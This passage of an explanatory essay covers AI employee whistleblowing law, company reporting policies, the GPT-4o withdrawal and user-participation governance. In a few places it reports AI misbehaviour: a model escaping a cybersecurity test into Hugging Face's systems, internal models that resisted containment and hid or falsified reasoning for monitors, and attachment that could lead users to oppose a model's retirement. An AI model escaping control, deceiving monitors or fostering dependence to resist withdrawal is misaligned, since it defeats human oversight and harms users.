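#### Letters on military use, 2026

In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their companies to refuse the two uses of AI that Anthropic had refused, mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Within days, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained limits on both. The signatories may have influenced those limits, but OpenAI had other reasons to include them, such as its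 public reputation.

Organising across competing companies could prevent a repeat of Project Maven, when other companies took over the work that Google gave up.

#### What a resignation costs

Resigning puts more pressure on a company than signing a letter, but it ends the employee's access to the evidence. Someone who leaves can describe the models she tested, but not later ones. Her departure can also make the remaining staff less cautious on average. Suppose 8 people on a team of 20 (40%) want to delay a launch, and 5 of them resign in protest. Only 3 of the remaining 15 (20%) now want a delay, so a manager could truthfully report that support for it has halved.

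### Legal protection in California and the EU

An employee can put the most pressure on a company by giving evidence to a regulator that can investigate or impose a penalty. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) has protected some employees of leading AI developers since January 2026. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, provides protection in Europe through member states' own laws. The AI Act provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* extends the Directive to breaches of the Act. This extension took effect on 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

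| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees if they report a breach of the law | Employees, contractors, trainees, shareholders, directors, job applicants and former staff, plus colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the law | An actual or very likely breach of EU law in the areas covered, including the AI Act |
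| Whom they may tell | The state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | The employer or a public authority, in either order |
| Going public | No explicit protection | Protection if an authority took no appropriate action in time, if the danger is imminent, or if telling an authority would risk retaliation or be unlikely to work |
| Burden of proof | Once the employee shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the employer needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | Once the employee shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had good grounds |

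EU law protects more people than California's and sometimes lets them go public. California's law is broader in one respect, because it covers some dangers that break no law. This closes only part of the gap criticized in the 2024 letter.

#### How California defines a catastrophe

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the AI giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

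The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that employees can rarely calculate the harm from a new risk as exactly as the law requires, and may therefore stay silent. The law would not cover the risk of a model helping a human criminal carry out a huge cyberattack. It also leaves out contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. A company that retaliates faces a state fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a large developer, though the employee can also sue for damages. Even if a report is accurate, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law.

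Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed the group of protected employees. A broad reading of the final wording would include most people who work on safety or information security, but a narrow one might include only a small team. Courts may have to decide which reading applies, so an employee may not know whether she is protected before she makes a report.

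SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* gives the example of nuclear tests in Nevada, which were lawful but seriously harmed people's health. An employee who fears a lawful Pentagon AI project therefore can't rely on the law's protection for reporting catastrophic risks. The EU's Directive likewise leaves the rules on classified information unchanged.

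#### An example: a model that escapes from a test

In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that if an employee had foreseen the danger and warned the government, her protection under current American law would have been unclear.

In California, she would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the escape could cause harm on the scale the law requires, or that OpenAI was breaking the law. In Europe, she would have needed to suspect a breach of EU law. But Article 2(8) of the EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. An employee worried about an unreleased model may therefore have no breach of the Act to report, though other EU laws, such as those on network security, could apply.

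New York's general whistleblower law might have helped more. It covers contractors and protects reports of a serious danger to public health or safety, even if only one person is at risk. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure website, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

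The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Senators proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and Congress was still considering them in August.

#### A European reporting channel for staff anywhere

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to an AI developer report anonymously to the EU's AI Office in any EU language. They can stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions. The office should normally tell them within three months what it has done about the report. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the office has had more power to act since 2 August 2026, when it began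 enforcing the AI Act.

*EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), explains that employees in California can also use the channel, although EU law won't protect them from retaliation. AIWI is a non-profit that supports such employees and advised on the channel's policies. In its survey, one employee of a leading AI company wanted a channel where they could be certain that sharing information was "both authorized and appropriate".

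### What companies promise their staff

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is broader than California law. It applies to everyone who works for OpenAI, including contractors, and covers any good-faith concern that the company's AI could harm customers or society. Staff can report anonymously, and they can go to a public authority without telling OpenAI first. They generally can't go to the press, because the policy lists media leaks as misconduct. According to its section on the EU, the law there sometimes protects public disclosure.

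OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from reports of misconduct. If an employee reports fraud, an investigator gathers evidence and determines whether someone broke a rule. If she reports an unsafe model, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. Under the policy, this is not a formal investigation, so the process can end with the employee being told that the right executives considered her warning and rejected it.

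This approach is reasonable when experts disagree about a risk, since perhaps nobody has broken a rule. It is less suitable when the executives who make the decision are the problem. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no separate route for reporting misconduct by senior leaders and no right of appeal. The policy also doesn't mention the monthly updates to whistleblowers or the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires OpenAI to provide, so employees who read only the policy won't know about them. AIWI still judged the policy the most comprehensive published by any leading AI company.

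Anthropic had internal reporting channels but no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). By January 2026 it had published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models. This policy is narrower than OpenAI's because it does not cover employees' concerns that the rules themselves are too weak. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies at that point.

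Some companies have resisted outside pressure. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. When AIWI asked companies to publish their policies, one sent it a legal demand to stop.

A company's promise may also be hard to enforce in court. AIWI cites research finding that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. Most people probably tell their employer first, so this doesn't prove that internal reports are more dangerous than external ones. But it is a good reason to see an independent lawyer before making a serious report.

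Retaliation is hard to establish. For example, in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to ChatGPT's planned adult mode and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell from the public accounts who is right. OpenAI shelved its plan for adult mode two months after dismissing her.

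### Staff who think the strongest models are unsafe

Mills (2026) reported in a November Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false version of it to satisfy human monitors.

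Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Staff also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" because the company's responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. It also said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

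Company leaders did not dismiss the danger either. Altman publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The dispute is therefore more about whether executives will accept the sacrifices needed to act on the risk than about whether it exists. Neither reply gave employees any new power over that decision.

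The report is good evidence that some well-informed people are worried, but it can't show how many. Two dozen people are a tiny share of the two companies' thousands of employees, and some of them may not work there. Anonymity protected them from retaliation, but it also prevents readers from checking whether a source tests dangerous models or only heard about the tests from someone else.

If companies kept their strongest models internal, customers and most outside testers would never use them. Employees would then be almost the only people able to report a fault, and European staff might have no breach of the AI Act to report.

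### Whom employees speak for

Visible protests are a poor guide to what most employees think. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in 2018, and fewer than 1 in 20 signed the Maven letter. The others may have disagreed with it, worried about their careers or never seen it. Journalists also hear mostly from employees unhappy enough to contact them. Protests also don't show how often employees succeed in changing decisions, because a company that delays a launch after an engineer's warning has little reason to announce it.

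A company could learn more by holding an anonymous vote of everyone who tested a model. Suppose 120 of 200 testers would release it now, 60 would repair it first and 20 would never release it. A journalist who spoke only to the 20 could write a true story about frightened staff, and management could truthfully reply that most testers supported the launch. Both would leave out the 60 who wanted repairs, although their view may be the most useful to the board. The count alone would not settle whether to release the model, because the 20 might include the only specialists in biological weapons. Testers should therefore also be able to give their reasons.

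Even a unanimous staff would not represent users or the public. AI researchers are mostly well paid and technically trained, and many own shares in the companies they work for. Their views can also differ sharply from the public's. In OpenAI's August 2025 exercise, many participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, while staff were among those who objected. The staff may well have understood the risks better. But when employees say that adults shouldn't have such a product even if it can be made safe, they are giving a moral opinion, which deserves no extra weight because they know the model well.

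## Settling disagreements and checking whether participation changed anything

Users, customers and employees who take part in decisions about AI will sometimes disagree with the company, and often with each other. Discussion settles some of these disputes, and somebody has to decide the rest. In *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a thesis on AI in city planning, Montréal residents who rated pictures of streets agreed more on some criteria after talking in small groups, but still disagreed on others.

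### The case for the company's final say

A company can argue that whoever pays for a mistake should control the decision. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* reports that a court has combined mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. Eight US states are also suing OpenAI over how ChatGPT earns users' trust, responds to vulnerable people and protects children, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026). Survey participants who vote for a looser rule will not be defendants in such cases. The company's argument is strong against letting participants force it to release something it considers dangerous, but weaker against letting them stop a release, because people seldom sue over a product that never reached them.

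The company also has confidential information about risks. As with the Model Spec, it could show this to a small panel but not to a thousand survey participants.

Participants can also make decisions that harm people who weren't consulted. Users of an image generator might vote to let it make fake nude images from photographs of strangers, who would have no vote. The company may be the only party to the decision with a legal duty towards those strangers, but it doesn't represent them. Giving a say to an organisation that does would protect them better than relying on the company's judgement alone.

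Finally, people sometimes want what harms them. They rate flattering answers highly, and Platformer describes research in which they also placed more trust in chatbots that endorsed their behaviour and were more inclined to return to them for advice. A vote among satisfied users could therefore keep a harmful chatbot in service. This argument needs limits, because a company could use it to dismiss any customer who complains.

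### The case for binding participation

"Responsible" has no fixed meaning, and a company that defines it alone can choose the definition that least affects its business. Suppose the maker of a companion chatbot considers three goals: fewer bad answers to people in crisis, more satisfied users, and fewer people who talk to the chatbot for four hours a day. The first goal takes engineering work, the second helps sales, and the third reduces use of the product. If the company adopts only the first two and publishes good results, its claims may all be accurate even though it has left out the goal that conflicts most with its business.

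Sincere staff can't always correct this, because they depend on managers who also have to earn money. Practitioners in Kallina's interviews described such conflicts. Binding participation gives some control to people who don't profit from the cheaper definition.

But participants have their own interests. Subscribers may prefer a cheap product to a carefully tested one, and call-centre agents may call a chatbot irresponsible because it threatens their jobs. Giving one group the final say could replace a definition of "responsible" that suits the company with one that suits that group. It is safer to give several groups authority over specific questions.

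### Participation-washing

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn researchers about participation-washing, which they have seen in international development, corporate design and city planning. They describe three kinds of participation.

- *Participation as work* includes labelling pictures or solving the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software. People often do this without pay, and sometimes without knowing that they are improving an AI system.
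- *Participation as consultation* means short projects in which experts ask for people's views. When a city requires a workshop before it approves a building, the experts may hold one and ignore what they hear.
- *Participation as justice* means a long partnership that benefits both sides.

Sloane and colleagues also identify a commercial obstacle. A software company profits by selling the same product in many places at little extra cost, but meaningful participation costs money in each new place. A company may therefore consult people about its first version, then sell the product in twenty countries without consulting anyone there.

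A company could reply that these critics set an impossible standard. Sloane and colleagues do say that it appears impossible to design genuinely just machine-learning products under current commercial conditions. If every company fails, the criticism gives none of them a reason to improve. Sloane and colleagues' practical advice is easier to follow. Besides consent and pay for contributors, they recommend consultations suited to each setting and a searchable database of failed participation projects.

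*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes an older example of the problem: in Africa in the 1920s, British officials governed through local chiefs, which made colonial rule look as if it had local consent. The paper quotes Arnstein's warning that participation without a redistribution of power lets the powerful "claim that all sides were considered". This criticism came from inside the industry, since six of the seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind and Birhane was an intern at DeepMind.

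Two of their case studies show why control over the results matters. In the Masakhane project, more than 400 people from over 20 countries worked on machine translation for African languages. They controlled how they did the work, including by voting on meeting agendas, and produced tests of translation quality for 39 languages. But companies with more data and computing power could use this work to build profitable products without benefiting the speakers. In New Zealand, Māori speakers also controlled who could profit from their work. They recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then refused to share the recordings with companies. They insisted that Māori should build any resulting technology and benefit directly from it.

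Birhane and her co-authors add that participation organised by private companies cannot replace democratic politics. This is a good reason not to let a company settle matters of public law through a consultation. It also limits what a binding panel can legitimately decide, because twelve customers have no more right than the company to decide what everybody may ask a chatbot about an election.

They also argue that some benefits of participation, such as confidence and shared knowledge, appear slowly and are hard to measure, so a simple cost-benefit calculation may make useful projects look wasteful. That is plausible, but a company whose programme achieves nothing could make the same argument. Companies can at least count the decisions that participants changed.

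### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o in August 2025 is a good test of these arguments because many users wanted to keep a model that the company considered less safe than its replacement.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that OpenAI gave no notice period and that existing conversations switched to the new model. Programmers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model.

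Thousands of people protested the removal of GPT-4o, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and some cancelled their subscriptions, according to *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025). On 8 August Altman announced that GPT-4o would return for subscribers, and that OpenAI would decide how long to keep it based on how many people used it. Four days later he promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. He admitted that suddenly removing models people depended on for their work "was a mistake", in a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

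The company reversed its decision within a day, which few consultations achieve, but these users had no authority over that decision. They could complain publicly and stop paying. The company restored the model only for paying users, which left out free users who were just as attached to it.

#### What the protesters wanted

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts during the first nine days. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and some did both. One user wrote that the sudden loss was a "huge blow" to a creative business. Demands for rights or a say in the decision appeared in 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15% of those that didn't. People may have been angry about how OpenAI made the change as well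 as the change itself, although posts collected in this way can't establish the cause.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a larger study, used an AI model to classify 61,846 posts published up to March 2026. In 46% of the posts that made a specific demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or accept responsibility, and in 42% they wanted to keep or restore access. They asked for compensation or another remedy for their loss in only 1%. Wu has not yet checked how reliably the model classified these demands, so the order of the top two could change. Both studies cover only people who cared enough to post under a campaign hashtag. OpenAI could have met many of their demands without keeping the model.

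#### Emotional dependence and retirement

Days before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It later reported in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer unsatisfactory responses than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. OpenAI had reason to think GPT-4o was worse for people in distress when it restored the model for paying users. In September it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. This may have protected some people, but it meant that users who chose GPT-4o did not always get it.

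In October OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users had conversations that indicated heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. That would be about 1.2 million of 800 million users. The estimate covers ChatGPT as a whole, so it can't show how much of this attachment GPT-4o caused.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered more of the warmth and control users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This percentage understates the model's popularity because most users could not choose it. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* reports that GPT-4o was available only to people who paid at least $20 a month, and that they had to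 select it in a submenu for every new chat. Even 0.1% of users could have been 100,000 people or several times that number.

People briefed on the decision told the newspaper about another reason. OpenAI officials had said internally that GPT-4o's potential for harm was difficult to contain and that they preferred to move users to safer models. The public announcement did not mention this, so users were left to argue about warmth and popularity while the company was also worried about safety.

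Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own copies of the model through the API. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign was still running in October. One campaigner wanted OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that people could run it themselves. This would preserve GPT-4o without requiring OpenAI to maintain it. But nobody can recall published weights, so this is the hardest remedy to reverse if the model is dangerous.

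#### What a responsible answer would have been

The strength of users' attachment doesn't settle the question. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that if a model can lead users to oppose its withdrawal, their attachment is a safety concern. The study suggests reading the protest as grief and not as a rational assessment of lost abilities. This explanation fits some of the posts Lai collected, but not those from people who had lost a work tool. On this reading, the more strongly users object, the less reason the company has to listen.

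Suddenly removing a model can also do harm. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve as they would for a friend, because they were losing support they relied on.

If OpenAI judged in August 2025 that GPT-4o was safe enough for a few more months, a responsible answer would have been to restore it for everyone who had recently used it, with a fixed end date and no new users. The company could have published its safety comparison with GPT-5 and asked clinicians and users attached to GPT-4o how to make the change easier. OpenAI and its users could have decided together how much notice to give and what to carry over to the new model. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to preserve parts of a user's relationship with the model.

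If OpenAI thought GPT-4o was endangering lives, it should have refused to restore the model and explained why, however many subscribers left. Users could not have settled this by voting, because they didn't have the evidence. Independent clinicians with access to that evidence could have checked the company's judgement.

OpenAI did some of what a responsible answer required. It restored the model, and it says users' feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But it gave no end date in August, left safety out of its public explanation in January, and gave users 15 days' warning, which is hard to describe as "plenty of notice". OpenAI treated programmers better. On 20 October 2026, Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reported the date GPT-4o would leave the API, 86 days ahead.

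### Five ways to settle a dispute

A company and its participants should agree on how to settle disputes before any arise. The five rules below give participants different amounts of power.

| Rule | What it can prevent | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Mistakes the company wants to correct | Participants may give up if nothing changes | OpenAI's August 2025 exercise |
| Duty to adopt or explain | Refusals without a reason | Staff time and awkward admissions | Meta's replies to its Oversight Board |
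| Joint committee | One side deciding alone | Delay and possible deadlock | Supervisory boards of large German companies |
| Veto over named matters | The particular harms participants fear most | It may also block something useful | Māori speakers' refusal to share recordings |
| Outside arbitration | Deadlock, and either side judging its own case | Fees, delay and an arbitrator who may not know the technology | Conciliation boards for German works councils |

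Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts. The board's rulings on individual posts are binding unless carrying them out would break the law. Meta also agreed to respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations within 60 days, but it can reject them. Binding rulings on single posts are easier for the company to accept than binding policy recommendations would be, because a new policy changes much more than a ruling on one post.

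Joint committees need a way to break ties. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, shareholders and workers each hold half the seats on the supervisory board. If the two sides disagree on a chair, the shareholders can choose one, and the chair has a second vote in a deadlock. Shareholders can therefore win in the end, but only after a meeting where workers have seen the plans and argued against them. Kaiser Permanente's task force also has equal numbers from each side, but it can only make recommendations.

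A veto is easiest to enforce when participants control something the company needs. The Māori speakers held the recordings, so they did not have to trust a company's promise. If a customer panel's veto exists only in company policy, the company can remove it by changing the policy.

Under a duty to adopt or explain, OpenAI would have had to answer the #Keep4o campaign's main demands in writing, which might have made the safety concern public. A joint committee could have settled the notice period. A veto limited to the notice period would have let users block any withdrawal with less than 90 days' notice, except in an emergency. If OpenAI had then declared an emergency, an independent clinician could have decided whether it was real.

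This combination gives each party the questions it can judge best. For most companies, a duty to adopt proposals or explain why not is a sensible minimum. It adds little work and leaves the final decision with the same people, but makes it harder for them to refuse a good proposal without giving a reason.

### The participation ledger

Participants can't enforce a promise that nobody recorded. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) proposes a *participation ledger*, a permanent record that software can read and auditors can search. For every contribution, the ledger records the date and type, the person's role, what they consented to, how the company will protect their privacy, what the company will pay them, and how others may reuse the material. People can appear under a pseudonym.

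The ledger then links each contribution to any change it influenced, and each change to a test that engineers can repeat on later versions. Mushkani gives the example of a workshop on waterfront design.

1. Participants notice that an image generator leaves out continuous paths for wheelchair users. A facilitator records the prompt, the complaint and the terms of consent and payment.
2. Engineers change the instructions given to the generator and link this change to the complaint.
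3. They add a fixed set of prompts and a scoring guide written by participants. The new version passes this test.
4. A later update fails the same test. A representative of the community issues a *capability voucher*, which pauses image generation until the fault is fixed and the test passes again.
5. The people who contributed the test receive *participation credits* because their work caught the fault. The organisation decides in advance how to convert credits into pay.

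The voucher could give participants real authority only if the organisation agrees to be bound by it. The organisation could program its release system to block a version that fails the test, or a public buyer could write the requirement into its contract with the developer. Without such an arrangement, the ledger would only record that the organisation had ignored a request to stop.

Each entry carries a digital fingerprint that no longer matches if somebody alters the entry, which makes tampering visible. The fingerprint can't reveal a complaint that nobody entered, or prevent an engineer from linking a popular proposal to a change the company had already planned. Mushkani suggests that community representatives also sign entries about changes, which would give them a chance to object.

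The ledger also carries risks for contributors, because an employer could use it to find out who complained. People could submit poor tests to collect credits, and detailed records take time that small community groups may not have. Mushkani recommends pseudonyms, restricted access, quality checks and limits on credits.

So far, there is more evidence about the need for a ledger than about its effects. Mushkani reviewed public documents from four participatory city-planning projects and had worked on at least three of them. Only one project stated its terms of payment, and none fully documented how contributions led to changes. Mushkani also checked that sample entries fit the proposed data format. The paper reports no use of the ledger in a working project, so we don't know whether a company would obey a voucher or whether contributors would earn a worthwhile amount.

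### Measuring participants' influence

Suppose participants make 50 proposals about a company's chatbot, and 30 of them match what the company already planned. The company adopts all 30 of those and 4 of the other 20.

| Proposals | Number | Adopted | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match existing plans | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Differ from existing plans | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All | 50 | 34 | 68% |

The company can truthfully report that it adopted 68% of the proposals. But 30 of the 50 proposals matched what it would have done anyway, and participants changed its plans in only 4 of the other 20 cases, or 20%. If it had rejected all 20, it could still have reported adopting 60%.

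To calculate the 20% figure, an outsider has to know what the company planned beforehand. The company should give a dated copy of its plans to someone independent before the consultation starts. Otherwise staff may sincerely remember a good proposal as something they had always intended to do.

The choice of what to count can distort other results too. In one workshop in Mushkani's thesis, residents compared images from a model trained on local preferences with images from the original model. They preferred the trained model's images 700 times, preferred the original's 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. Residents therefore favored the trained model in 70% of the comparisons where they had a preference, but in only 33% of all comparisons.

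The 20% figure is more informative than the 68%, but it treats every proposal as equally important. If participants gave the 4 adopted proposals one point each for importance and the 16 rejected ones three points each, the company would have adopted only 4 of 52 points, or about 8%. All four adopted proposals might also have come from the same group, or might never get beyond a policy document. A company should therefore publish results for each group and check a year later which proposals it has carried out.

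This measure also misses some influence. The score wouldn't rise if a manager dropped a bad idea before the consultation because she expected participants to object, or used their support to save a good plan from budget cuts. The score can also overstate influence, since the company may have adopted one of the four proposals because a regulator demanded the same thing. It also leaves out any subject the company kept off the agenda, because participants couldn't propose changes to it.

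Most importantly, the figure measures influence, not whether the result was good. The 16 rejected proposals might have been illegal or harmful to other people, and a company could score 100% by agreeing to all its users' requests for flattery. The figure should therefore appear next to the reasons for each refusal. OpenAI's explanations for the proposals it refused or deferred in August 2025 help readers judge those decisions better than a percentage would have.

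### Signs of an empty consultation

Outsiders rarely see a company's internal plans, but they can look for these signs.

- The company announced the product, signed the contract or set the launch date before it asked anyone.
- It can't name a decision that participants could have changed.
- It chose the participants, wrote the questions and summarised the answers without any outside check.
- It publishes how many people took part but not what they asked for.
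- Every proposal it reports adopting resembles something it had already announced.
- It gives no reasons for its refusals, or gives reasons that differ from those its staff give in private.
- It never showed participants the final decision or asked whether it had understood them.
- Participants may not describe the consultation publicly, even with the confidential details removed.
- The people most likely to object, such as a trade union or a patients' group, were missing from the list of participants.

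One sign alone proves little, because a small company may have forgotten to publish its reasons, or a legal duty may have left it no options to offer participants. Several signs together justify asking the company for its plans from before the consultation and its reply to each proposal. An outsider should also speak to a few participants whose proposals the company rejected, since they are most likely to know whether anyone considered those proposals.
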